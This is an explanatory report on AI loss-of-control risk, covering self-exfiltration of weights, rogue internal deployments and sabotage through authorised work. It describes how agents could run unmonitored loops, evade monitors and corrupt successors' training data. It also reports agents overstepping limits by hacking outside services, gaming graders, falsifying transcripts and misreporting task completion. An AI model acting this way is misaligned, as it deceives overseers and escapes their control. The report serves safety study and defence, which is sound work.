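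The estimates of size and traffic are also uncertain. One reader of the post put both the daily output of a datacenter and the size of a leading model at 1 to 10 terabytes. The evidence included Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok 4 and a reference to "multi-terabyte model weights" in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

Upload limits offer little protection to a model that consists of public weights plus a small private addition. Developers can customise a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues say adapters are typically 10 to 200 megabytes. They estimate that a team of about 20 people doing AI safety work sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day. Even if uploads were limited to that amount, an adapter could be uploaded in 20 minutes to eight hours.

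At least two developers report controls of this kind. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. OpenAI's repair plan after the July breach includes "volumetric detection" on approved network connections, meaning software that detects unusual amounts of data. An alarm is weaker than a cap because someone has to respond before the transfer finishes. In June, OpenAI staff let a test run continue after an alarm. Neither company said in its announcement how much data can leave before the control takes effect.

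### Surviving outside

A copied model still has to find hardware, pay for it and avoid being shut down. Researchers call the whole process autonomous replication. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests for it with 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, getting copies running on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods.

The five leading models that AISI tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but they succeeded at many of the tasks that replication requires and were improving rapidly. They could rent cloud computers and exfiltrate weights protected by simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that financial and other companies run on new customers, and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

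AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results, from the third quarter of 2025. The five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, the early stages of replication, but worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI found progress on several of these skills, though only in controlled, simplified environments. It warns that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

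The incidents of 2026 provide more recent evidence about some of these skills, from outside a test designed to measure them. OpenAI's agents held on to a shared service for more than a week and ran code on other organisations' machines, so they would probably do better at the later stages than the models of 2025. But as far as anyone has reported, the agents' own model stayed on OpenAI's chips. They never had to find enough hardware for a large model, set it up and keep paying for it, so the incidents provide little evidence about the most expensive part of survival.

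### Whether weights left OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI has not said publicly whether its agents reached any model's weights, or whether any weights left the company. Its report on how the agents hacked Hugging Face lists data and credentials that they obtained. Weights are not on the list, but the report doesn't state that they were safe. METR and Redwood also investigated, but they couldn't settle the question because the extent of the security breach was outside their agreed scope.

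OpenAI took steps to protect the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. By July 23 it had stopped all work on the model's family and locked down the weights. On July 28, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the family that it had not identified earlier. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began replacing the encryption keys.

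A careful company might do all this as a precaution, so these steps are not evidence that the agents had reached the weights. New keys would protect the files OpenAI still has, but not an unencrypted copy already outside its systems. OpenAI found another checkpoint late, which suggests it did not start with a complete list of where its weights were in use.

Most people who debated the incident online thought it unlikely that any weights had left OpenAI's network. The agents' code ran on execution servers, and the weights were presumably on separate, better-protected machines. To reach them, the agents would have had to move through much more of the network, which would probably have set off more alarms. The agents also showed little sign of a motive. The projects that METR describes were mostly attempts to fool the test's grader, and a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer would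 not have helped with that.

However, the agents had internet access for 12 days, from July 8 until OpenAI cut back outgoing traffic on July 20. At a steady 8 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, they could have sent out 1 terabyte in that time. OpenAI says only that the research model's size is comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the agents' indirect routes may have been too slow to sustain that speed. But the time available doesn't rule out a copy, so the case for thinking the weights weren't copied out depends almost entirely on the agents not having reached them.

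The participants disagreed more about who should bear the burden of proof. Some saw no reason to ask about the weights when nothing suggested they had been copied. Others argued that after every escape, a developer should have to show that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. They pointed out that OpenAI had failed to notice for days that its agents had escaped, which makes its silence about the weights less reassuring.

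The second group has the better argument, even though the first is probably right about what happened. Copied weights could stay hidden for a long time, and it is fairly easy to find out whether any were copied. OpenAI could publish whether its storage records show any agent reading the weights, and how much data left the affected clusters between May and July. It would also have to explain why those records can be trusted, since the agents obtained credentials for one of its security monitoring tools on July 19.

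## Rogue internal deployment: unauthorised agents inside the developer

A model can run without its developer's safeguards while still on the developer's network. The weights, chips and inference software are already there, so an agent could use them to start more agents that nobody approved and no monitor covers. Anthropic treats this as a separate danger from self-exfiltration. METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its own models lists the nine routes to catastrophe that the company considered, with "Persistent Rogue Internal Deployment" as a separate entry.

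### Two definitions

Shlegeris's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Redwood Research, 2024) defines a rogue deployment as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent. These measures are protections the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. Examples are a weaker, trusted model that reads the agent's transcripts, and security that makes the weights harder to steal.

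His definition covers rogue deployments no matter who starts them. A misaligned system could start one, but so could an employee who skips a safety step out of laziness, or a senior manager who wants the model's help in a power struggle. Hackers who had broken in but couldn't get the weights out could run the model inside the company and use it from outside.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Whether a deployment counts as rogue therefore depends on what people know and have allowed, and the definition does not mention safeguards.

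The two definitions usually agree, because an agent that nobody knows about will normally lack safeguards too. They differ if a manager tells staff to run the model with its monitoring off. Shlegeris would call that rogue, but METR's wording doesn't cover it, because people know about the agents and have permitted them. The definitions also differ if an agent starts ten more agents through the official service, where automated monitors read everything they do but no person knows they exist. Only METR's wording covers this case, because all the safety measures are present.

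METR's wording is also loose, because whether people permit the agents seems to matter more than whether they know about them. Read strictly, the wording requires that people do neither, so a deployment would stop being rogue as soon as someone found it. But METR also considers whether a rogue deployment could survive an effort to shut it down, which assumes that the company has found it.

### Hard cases

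| Case | Safety measures absent (Shlegeris) | No human knowledge or permission (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten agent that is still running | Only if its checks lapsed when the project ended | Unclear: someone permitted it, but nobody now knows about it |
| An agent that starts helpers through an approved feature | No | No |
| An agent that starts helpers with their checks off | Yes | Yes, if nobody allowed it |
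| Thieves who run stolen weights on their own computers | Yes, but outside the developer | No: the thieves know and intend it |
| A jailbreak that keeps working for months | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents of July 2026 | Probably not | No, though nobody permitted their cooperation |

A forgotten agent may be harmless, but it still has its credentials. A developer that can't list its forgotten agents would also struggle to identify a rogue one.

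The helper scenario has already occurred on a small scale. The unlogged sub-agent at Anthropic that deleted other people's jobs arguably meets both definitions. It ran without its permission checks because of outdated instructions, so a rogue deployment doesn't require a misaligned system.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its rules. Shlegeris imagines one powerful enough to make the trusted monitor approve everything for a long time. He counts this as a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, because the monitor is still in place and reads every transcript, even though it no longer flags anything.

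The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the hardest to classify. OpenAI had launched them on its own scaffolds, and each of their decisions came from its inference servers, but it had not permitted them to cooperate on the message board that METR investigated. This was a failure of containment during an approved deployment. It would have become a rogue deployment if the agents had used their administrator access to start agents of their own, and no published account reports that they did. They still did more damage than one hidden copy of a model probably would have, so whether an incident counts as a rogue deployment is a poor guide to its severity.

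### What each variant needs

Shlegeris's description of the three servers, written for Redwood Research, includes three ways an agent could set up a rogue internal deployment. The table shows which components each method uses.

| Variant | Where the unauthorised loop runs | What the agent needs | Where the developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop and own copy of the model | Execution server | The weights, enough chips and inference software | The execution server's chips and the controls around it |
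| Own loop that calls the shared model | Execution server | A credential for the inference service and a connection to it | The inference server, which handles every request |
| Compromised official service | Scaffold server or inference server | Control of that server, or a code change that the company installs | Code review, installation controls and the servers themselves |

Shlegeris considers an agent running its own copy of the model in its own loop the easiest variant to imagine. If the developer has put the weights on the execution server for an experiment, the agent only has to write a scaffold and run the model on the server's chips. He thinks this might take twenty lines of simple Python. This copy doesn't use the official scaffold or inference servers, so any checks on those servers don't apply.

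An agent that calls the shared model doesn't need the weights or special chips, and many research agents already have the credential to call it for their experiments. But every request goes to a server that the agent doesn't control. Shlegeris expects basic monitoring there to catch requests that blatantly come from an unauthorised scaffold. Such requests would be harder to catch at a company whose agents also test new scaffolds, unless the inference service had a list of approved experiments.

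Compromising an official service is harder, since the agent has to break into a well-protected server or get a harmful change through review. But the agent would gain more, because an official service already has a lot of compute and broad permissions, and the inference server also has the weights.

Whether a rogue deployment is a nuisance or a disaster depends on how much computing power it has. At the low end, Shlegeris imagines an agent running an unauthorised scaffold on GPUs approved for a 100 GPU-hour training job. At the high end, a model controls most of a datacenter's computing power without anyone noticing. He worries about small deployments mainly because they could lead to larger ones. He suggests that even ten GPUs for one hour would let an agent take thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence, which it could use to look for a way to run for longer.

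That estimate looks high for a large model. If a 1-terabyte model needs at least seven chips just to hold its weights, ten chips could run only one copy. Two thousand actions in an hour would leave 1.8 seconds for each, which is too little for a model that reasons at length before it acts. A few hundred actions an hour is more realistic for one agent, although one copy of a model can serve several agents at once.

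### Whether this is easier than taking the weights out

One reader of Shlegeris's design objected that a rogue internal deployment looks no easier than self-exfiltration. If the weights are on the inference server, an agent has to get them onto the execution server before it can run its own copy, and reaching the weights is the hard part of stealing them.

If a developer keeps its best weights off the execution servers, an agent would have to break into the inference server or the storage behind it to get them, whether it planned to run them inside the company or send them out. Strict limits on who can connect to those machines would protect against both.

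Other cases don't involve a break-in, because the agent either already has the model's weights for its experiment or calls the shared inference service without accessing the weights.

Even an agent that has the weights would find it harder to take them out of the company than to run them there. The developer already has the storage and hardware that the agent would otherwise have to find elsewhere. An upload limit doesn't affect a copy that stays inside, and the developer can't restrict traffic between its own machines nearly as tightly, because training depends on moving large files between them.

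Shlegeris thinks that rogue internal deployments might be much harder to prevent than weight exfiltration, and might be the bigger problem, mostly because he is optimistic that simple measures can keep weights from leaving the developer. He adds that the problem is probably serious if agents do a lot of research with direct access to weights, and less serious if an API is enough for their work.

Once the developer discovers a rogue internal deployment, it is in a much better position than after a theft. It knows where its datacenter is and can shut the whole thing down. That decision would be hard, because a shutdown would be very expensive and would stop the company's research and perhaps its service to customers.

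### The argument from AI labour

The main reason to single out rogue deployments is an argument about how much work a catastrophe takes. By a catastrophe, Shlegeris means a final outcome such as an AI system gaining enormous power or starting a war. An escape from the datacenter is only a step on the way. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Causing a catastrophe is hard. It takes either a few actions far beyond human ability or a great many lesser ones. AI systems that aren't far more capable than people will need a great many.
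2. If agents do this work in approved deployments, the developer's safety measures have a chance to catch every action.
3. Starting a rogue deployment takes few actions, and once it is running those safety measures no longer apply.
4. A misaligned system's likeliest route to a catastrophe therefore begins with a rogue deployment.

The more monitored actions an agent needs to start a rogue deployment, the more likely it is to be caught. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others. An agent that needs 20 monitored actions will go unnoticed about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), while one that needs 1,000 will go unnoticed only about once in 23,000 attempts.

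Shlegeris argues that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, should show that with the developer's safety measures in place, its AI systems won't cause a catastrophe directly and no rogue deployment will start. People often leave the second part to the security team. Shlegeris thinks this is a mistake, because agents that write software inside a developer will probably need permissions that they could also use to start a rogue deployment.

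The first premise is most convincing for agents with no special position. Malicious people haven't managed to overpower a society from outside, which suggests that doing so would take an immense amount of work. An agent inside an AI developer has more leverage. It might hide a flaw in the code that trains a later model, or corrupt that model's training data, and leave the later model to do the rest. Shlegeris accepts that sabotaging a successor's alignment is the most compelling example he has heard of how a few actions could cause a catastrophe. Four of the nine routes in Anthropic's report involve sabotaging safety research, code or training data, and none of the four requires a rogue deployment.

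The second premise is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic, because a monitor's mistakes are rarely independent. A trick that gets past a monitor once will often work again, so an agent that had found such a trick could take 1,000 actions at little more risk than taking a single action. Shlegeris notes that agents might also do large amounts of harmful work under observation by reasoning in a code that monitors don't recognise, or by slanting many answers too slightly for anyone checking a sample to notice. A developer can also miss chances to catch them, as in Shlegeris's example of a company whose privacy promises prevent it from examining how customers use its models. Inside a developer, the volume of agent activity could similarly prevent staff from examining much of it.

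As for the third premise, starting a rogue deployment does look easy when the weights and chips are on the execution server. But to cause a catastrophe, the deployment also has to last and have enough compute for all the work involved. A single hidden copy that staff find within two weeks has escaped the monitors but gained little time. So the argument must also assume that a small rogue deployment can grow, or stay hidden long enough to cause a catastrophe.

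Critics have also asked whether the category is clearly defined. A safety measure may be switched off, run with a fault, or run as designed without giving the protection its developer wanted. One reader argued that a monitor defeated by a lasting jailbreak might as well be absent. Shlegeris replied that he was making a narrower distinction between a model that runs in the system its developer designed and one that ends up in a fundamentally different system.

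His reply settles the clear cases. A jailbroken agent is still in the original system, but an agent running its own loop is not. His reply helps less with an agent that removes one check from its official scaffold and leaves the others in place. The reader's underlying point also stands, because a jailbroken agent could do as much harm as one in a rogue deployment.

The distinction is still useful to a defender, even if it is blurred, because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Comparing a list of approved agents with what is actually running on the chips would reveal an unapproved loop. It would not expose a jailbroken agent, which is on the list, so catching one calls for a better monitor.

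### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR examined how close real agents were to being able to start and sustain a rogue deployment. Its assessment covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company approve which non-public details to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

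METR assessed whole companies because an agent's chance of success depends partly on its surroundings. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers advice organisation, adds that existing transparency laws apply to models when they go on sale. A company could use a more powerful model internally for months, or never sell it at all.

METR divided its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the attempts would get past the safeguards).

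**Means.** METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did best when they could easily check their progress. On MirrorCode, a test METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take a person weeks to recreate. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

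METR's researcher at Anthropic devised a test that shows the weakness in strategy. As 80,000 Hours reports, he collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Agents also made obvious mistakes when they tried to conceal what they were doing, and some of these mistakes drew the monitors' attention. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, but it made nothing in any of four runs.

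A small rogue deployment would be much easier to start than a large one. METR concluded that agents could take roughly as much computing power as their human users had access to, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from a user who wasn't looking closely. At Anthropic, the researcher found that this much computing power could be enough to run about one copy of a leading model.

**Motive.** Most of the evidence is about cheating. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Cheating rates are far lower on ordinary work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% and 10% for the two models before it.

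Cheating could lead to a rogue deployment if an agent ran short of computing power. In one case, a task required Opus 4.6 to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the output, then used a free model it found online. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of shortage the main reason models in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment.

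This is much stronger evidence of a motive for small, brief deployments than for lasting ones. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task has little use for it afterwards. METR also looked for evidence of longer-term aims. It considered the incentives in the companies' training, the results of their own adversarial tests, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations or to benchmarks of how often models misbehave, and it knew of no real case of egregious power-seeking.

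**Opportunity.** The most direct evidence comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. With modest effort, he disabled or fooled the existing monitors. But METR points out that nobody was monitoring his notes and planning. Monitors with access to those would have caught him almost immediately.

A model is in a worse position than Rein because it has to plan in writing. METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. The companies also shared enough about their models' design to show that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. This protection works only where a developer reads the reasoning, and OpenAI did not read it in its hacking tests that July.

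Rein judged that Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss a malicious Claude on any one occasion. But the model would need to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and he expected the company to catch it within a few days or, at most, weeks. Staff could then find and undo most of what it had done. His estimate gives some practical support to the second premise of the argument from AI labour, at least for models that are bad at deceiving monitors.

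According to 80,000 Hours, as of May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. Such a rule makes it harder for an agent to run its own copy of the model, but does not stop an agent from calling the shared inference service.

METR's overall finding depends on how much resistance a rogue deployment would meet:

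| What the deployment would have to withstand | Could agents manage it in February and March 2026? |
|---|---|
| A user's casual oversight | Plausibly, if the deployment was small |
| An active investigation by the company | Not at any significant scale |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

This is a judgement about what agents could have done, not a report of an actual rogue deployment. It is also relevant to the premise missing from the argument from AI labour. In early 2026, agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the skill to make it highly robust, and a catastrophe would require much more than a few weeks of work by one copy of a model.

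### How far to trust the assessment

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which made METR more independent than in its earlier work with them, but they could still influence the report in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. The public therefore can't know whether another company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad.

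Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Its threshold for objecting to redactions was fairly high. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR says its work depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and it stands by its conclusions.

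These limits probably affect the detail more than the main finding, because METR still published the uncomfortable conclusion that agents at all four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. The reassuring conclusion, that such deployments wouldn't be robust, is harder for outsiders to check because it depends partly on private information about monitoring. Only Anthropic had a METR researcher testing its monitors from inside, in a project that one of its own staff had proposed separately. At the other three companies, METR relied more on what the companies told it.

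The finding is also old for this field. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Less than four months after its assessment window closed, OpenAI's agents showed more skill at coordination and hacking than METR had described in the spring. The July incident is weaker evidence about stealth, since the agents made little effort to hide their traffic, though some falsified parts of their own transcripts. One of the investigators wrote in late August that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months. This personal forecast assumed that progress would remain extremely fast.

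METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by early December it had not published a second assessment of the four companies. Its recent work is narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of that report. METR's November assessment of Anthropic concerns how much AI is speeding up research.

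More direct evidence may come from an arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an Anthropic employee's and lets METR publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). This covers only one developer, though, and a rogue deployment could start at any of them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field still lacks a shared understanding of the current risk of losing control of AI, what companies are doing about it, and how well their efforts work. Cotra, who helped lead METR's spring assessment, wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

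## Harm through work the agents are allowed to do

A misaligned agent can harm its developer by delivering bad work. It is allowed to write code, prepare data and report results, and bad work in any of these can do damage. The agent can cause this harm while running on its official scaffold under the developer's monitors, without leaving its sandbox or running a hidden copy of itself.

### How this differs from escape and rogue deployment

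Suppose a user tells an agent to clean a training dataset. If the agent breaks into another server and alters a dataset it has no permission to open, an access log may record the intrusion. If it instead corrupts the dataset it was told to clean, the log will contain only permitted access, so the developer can find the damage only by examining the data.

A misaligned agent can cause harm without intending to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, covers misaligned actions that raise the risk of later disaster as a side effect, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Investigators may struggle to tell sabotage from a mistake, because both can leave the same faulty line of code. The agent's written reasoning might show which it was, but only if the developer kept it and the agent mentioned its aim there.

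Authorised work can also lead to an escape or a rogue deployment once the company installs it. Code on the scaffold server runs with that server's permissions, which the agent doesn't have. If a change removed the scaffold's check on proposed commands, every agent on that scaffold would run without one of its intended safety measures, which fits Shlegeris's definition of a rogue deployment. A change to network settings could let code get out of its sandbox, and altered code on the inference server is one possible way for the model's weights to get out.

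### One code change, from sandbox to server

Suppose an employee asks an agent to make the scaffold server start new sessions faster. The agent edits a copy of the scaffold's code on its execution server, then submits a pull request, a proposed change with a description of its purpose.

The table follows the change. Most of the checks come from Anthropic's April 2026 account, and the rule on approval before installation comes from OpenAI's 2024 description of its infrastructure.

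| Stage | What happens | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution server | The agent edits the code and tries it out | A sandbox, or a classifier that can block individual commands |
| Code repository | The agent submits a pull request | A Claude model looks for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and effects that don't match the stated purpose |
| Automated testing | The pipeline runs the new code | Tests confirm that the change keeps fixed security rules, such as a ban on traffic between two machines |
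| Human review | An employee reads the change | The employee approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections |
| Installation | The pipeline puts the approved version on the scaffold server | Several people must approve code before it goes live |
| Production | The scaffold server runs the new code for every agent that uses it | Security tools watch network traffic, and monitors read the transcript of the agent's work after the fact |

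The automated tests are useful because they don't depend on anyone understanding the change. If the new code lets two machines communicate when they shouldn't, the test fails, whether someone did it deliberately or by accident. But the tests cover only the rules that somebody thought to write down.

Reviewers have to judge everything else, but they don't see all of it. At Anthropic, people review the large majority of nontrivial code that goes directly into model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. The automated reviewer also matters mainly for infrastructure, because staff merge research code into the main codebase less consistently. A change to the scaffold may therefore get more scrutiny than a script for an experiment, even if the experiment tests whether a safety measure works.

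The automated reviewer may also be too weak to catch subtle faults. In April it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is less capable than Mythos Preview, the model whose code it had to check. A stronger reviewer from the same model family might share the aims of the model that wrote the code. Human reviewers would avoid that problem, but Anthropic already calls human review a bottleneck.

### Researchers' permissions or control of the infrastructure

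The danger of such changes depends on which systems the agents work on. In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, Shlegeris compares two levels of access for agents at a hypothetical company, where huge numbers of them do AI research and may be conspiring against the company.

In the more hopeful case, the agents have roughly the permissions of a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They submit jobs to the cluster's scheduler but don't build the cluster, and the infrastructure stops each job from affecting anything it has no permission to touch. In the worse case, agents rewrite the infrastructure that every agent's boundaries depend on, including the scheduler, the operating system's kernel, the routers and the software that connects the chips.

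Agents will probably need no more permissions than human researchers have. Much of their work is generating training data, improving algorithms and making calculations run faster. Shlegeris guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from parts of the system that aren't critical to security. Cheap AI labour could even improve security, because agents can work under detailed permission rules that human researchers would find too annoying.

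A shortage of computing power is the main pressure in the other direction. Shlegeris takes his numbers from the AI 2027 scenario, in which the leading company has seven times as much computing power by March 2027 and runs 200,000 AI programmers at 30 times human speed. They are equivalent to six million human programmers, about 10,000 times as many as the company had before. Each of those six million would have roughly a thousandth of the computing power that a programmer had in 2025. He calls these numbers sloppy, but it is clear enough that computing power per programmer would fall.

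Human researchers often waste computing power to save their own time, for example by rebuilding a container from scratch to avoid software conflicts. With agents making labour plentiful, a company would want to use more labour to save computing power. It might have many agents share one machine and coordinate among themselves, which would make it much harder to track what information passed between them. This would weaken security by removing existing barriers, even if no agent wrote any new infrastructure.

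Companies would also have other reasons to write new code. Some recent networking equipment lets customers program it, so someone has to write security-critical software for it. Agents might also be able to make existing infrastructure much faster. A company might even rewrite its systems to improve security, because it fears that attackers know about flaws in off-the-shelf software or because it has to build a better-protected datacenter quickly.

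Shlegeris says he is quite unsure how this will turn out. Developers in 2026 seem to fall between his two cases. Anthropic doesn't let Mythos Preview manage access controls, which is closer to the hopeful case. But Anthropic's agents repair clusters and write most of the company's new code, and OpenAI's agents write infrastructure code as well.

Agents could be dangerous even in the hopeful case, where the infrastructure has no flaws to exploit, and most of Shlegeris's own work on threats from AI agents is about this case. An agent whose experiment includes the weights of a powerful model could start a rogue deployment without breaking any rule that a cloud provider enforces on its customers. An agent that generates training data could covertly corrupt it. Shlegeris also doubts that even good security would hold if vastly superhuman systems put the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years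 of human work into hacking it. OpenAI's agents took control of a package mirror in June 2026 with far less work than that.

### Sabotage of research and of successor models

Corrupted training data is especially serious at an AI developer, because it can shape the next model. Stix and colleagues describe a future in which agents, on their own, come up with research ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and merge the results into the company's codebase. If these agents were scheming, they could sabotage safety research that threatened them or their successors. They could also modify their own training or subtly change the systems that monitor them.

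Stix and colleagues expect such a system to behave well at first. In their example, a company gives an AI system the broad mission of improving AI research, and the system cuts the cost of training to a third. Impressed, the developers give it more resources and independence. Then it runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal. Whenever it quietly gets around one, its research goes faster, which reinforces the habit. In the most extreme version, the pursuit of power eventually replaces the original mission.

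OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for probing systems outside their tasks, which is evidence for the middle of this scenario. The end of the scenario is still hypothetical, because it requires a drive for power that persists after the task ends and that the developer fails to notice through several rounds of testing.

Faster research would also leave less time for that testing. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. If AI systems raised this to nine times, a year's progress at the old rate would take six months, since 3 × 3 = 9. Developers would have an incentive to replace each research system as soon as a better one existed, so staff might have only half as long to discover that its experiments had misled them.

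Anthropic's risk update examines how an agent might corrupt a successor's training data. Giving the successor hidden aims that affect everything it does would be difficult, because the agent would need enough bad data to change the model without making any single example obviously suspicious or the total large enough to prompt an investigation. Anthropic thinks it would be much easier to create data for misbehaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, though harder to write the code for this without a monitor noticing. The company automatically filters much, but not all, of its training data, and staff check samples by hand.

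### Models as insiders

Companies and governments already have ways to deal with people who misuse legitimate access. Stix and colleagues compared a scheming research system to an insider threat that works at 100 times human speed. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues) takes the comparison further and argues that US government agencies should treat the models they use as potential insider risks. Apollo Research wrote the June 2026 policy memorandum with the AI Policy Network.

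Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access to something important, and actions that can damage national security, whether intentionally or not. Models now have the access, since the US military runs them on classified networks. In experiments, models have also leaked information, sabotaged work, blackmailed people and tried to copy their own weights. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the agencies' insider programmes may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under the conditions in which agencies will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and monitors.

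The comparison is useful because it directs attention to what an agent is allowed to do rather than how it might break in. One of the memorandum's human examples is a San Francisco network engineer who denied the city control over parts of its own network. A barrier against outsiders wouldn't have stopped him, because he had legitimate administrator access.

Anthropic's plans also have a gap. The company designed its protection for model weights to stop criminals, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". The protection does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent that works on inference software could have the same access, and Anthropic says it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access.

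The comparison with employees is weaker when there are many agents. A company with a thousand employees can expect most of them to be honest, and can ask one to check another's work. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights, so if one would sabotage an experiment in a certain situation, the others probably would too. Approval by a second agent therefore adds little protection if that agent is a copy of the first.

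Copies still have to coordinate to carry out a complicated plan. Anthropic argues that if a plan spread to hundreds of its agents over a few days, a person or a monitor would probably come across it. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July doesn't refute this, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring their reasoning. But OpenAI's staff had seen the board in May, which suggests that coming across a plan helps only if somebody understands it and acts.

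Programmes that guard against human insiders rely partly on noticing that a person is heading towards a harmful act and intervening early. An agent might start and finish a harmful task within an hour, which would leave little time to intervene. The threat of dismissal or prison may also have no effect on it. But unlike an employer with its staff, a developer can pause every copy of a model at once.

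A new model also has no history to vet, so Anthropic uses the record of earlier models. It saw no signs of coherent hidden goals in them, and it trains new models in similar ways. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases. The record would also show no signs of hidden goals if a model had them but did nothing detectable because it had decided it couldn't risk getting caught.

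In other ways, a developer can learn more about a model than about an employee. It can read the model's reasoning, record everything it does, and put it in the same situation thousands of times with one detail changed. Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". This fairly describes the damage each could do, but preventing that damage requires quite different methods for models than for people.

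### Measured evidence on sabotage

METR's spring assessment of four developers concentrated on rogue deployments, so it doesn't settle how likely this kind of harm is. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. One reason was that Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

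In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for earlier models. It has since raised its rating to low, because the incidents in hacking tests made it less certain how its models behave.

The April assessment covers four kinds of harm through authorised work. For each, Anthropic listed its reasons for reassurance, none of which it rated as strong.

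| Kind of harm | Moderate reasons for reassurance | Weak reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, deliberately poor work on safety research | The model probably wouldn't try; staff don't rely on its work without checking | Monitoring; training that rewards good work on similar tasks |
| A few well-chosen acts against safety research | The model probably wouldn't try; monitoring | Staff don't rely on its work without checking |
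| Hidden weaknesses in code | The model probably wouldn't try; monitoring and code review; ordinary security tools | None listed |
| Corrupted training data | The model probably wouldn't try | Data review and monitoring; better checks in future |

For training data, the only moderately strong reason to think harm is unlikely is that the model probably wouldn't try. Deliberately poor safety research is also hard to detect because it looks like ordinary incompetence. Anthropic expects that, on a project that is a staff member's main priority, such work wouldn't lead to a fundamentally wrong conclusion or make an experiment take more than four times as long. A fourfold delay could still matter a great deal if safety research has to keep up with faster models.

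Anthropic also measured whether Mythos Preview could hide what it was doing. In a test called SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When reasoning at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. When told to act only if confident, it attempted just one of the tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. In a second test, the same instructions made it less successful, so the 35% result may have been luck.

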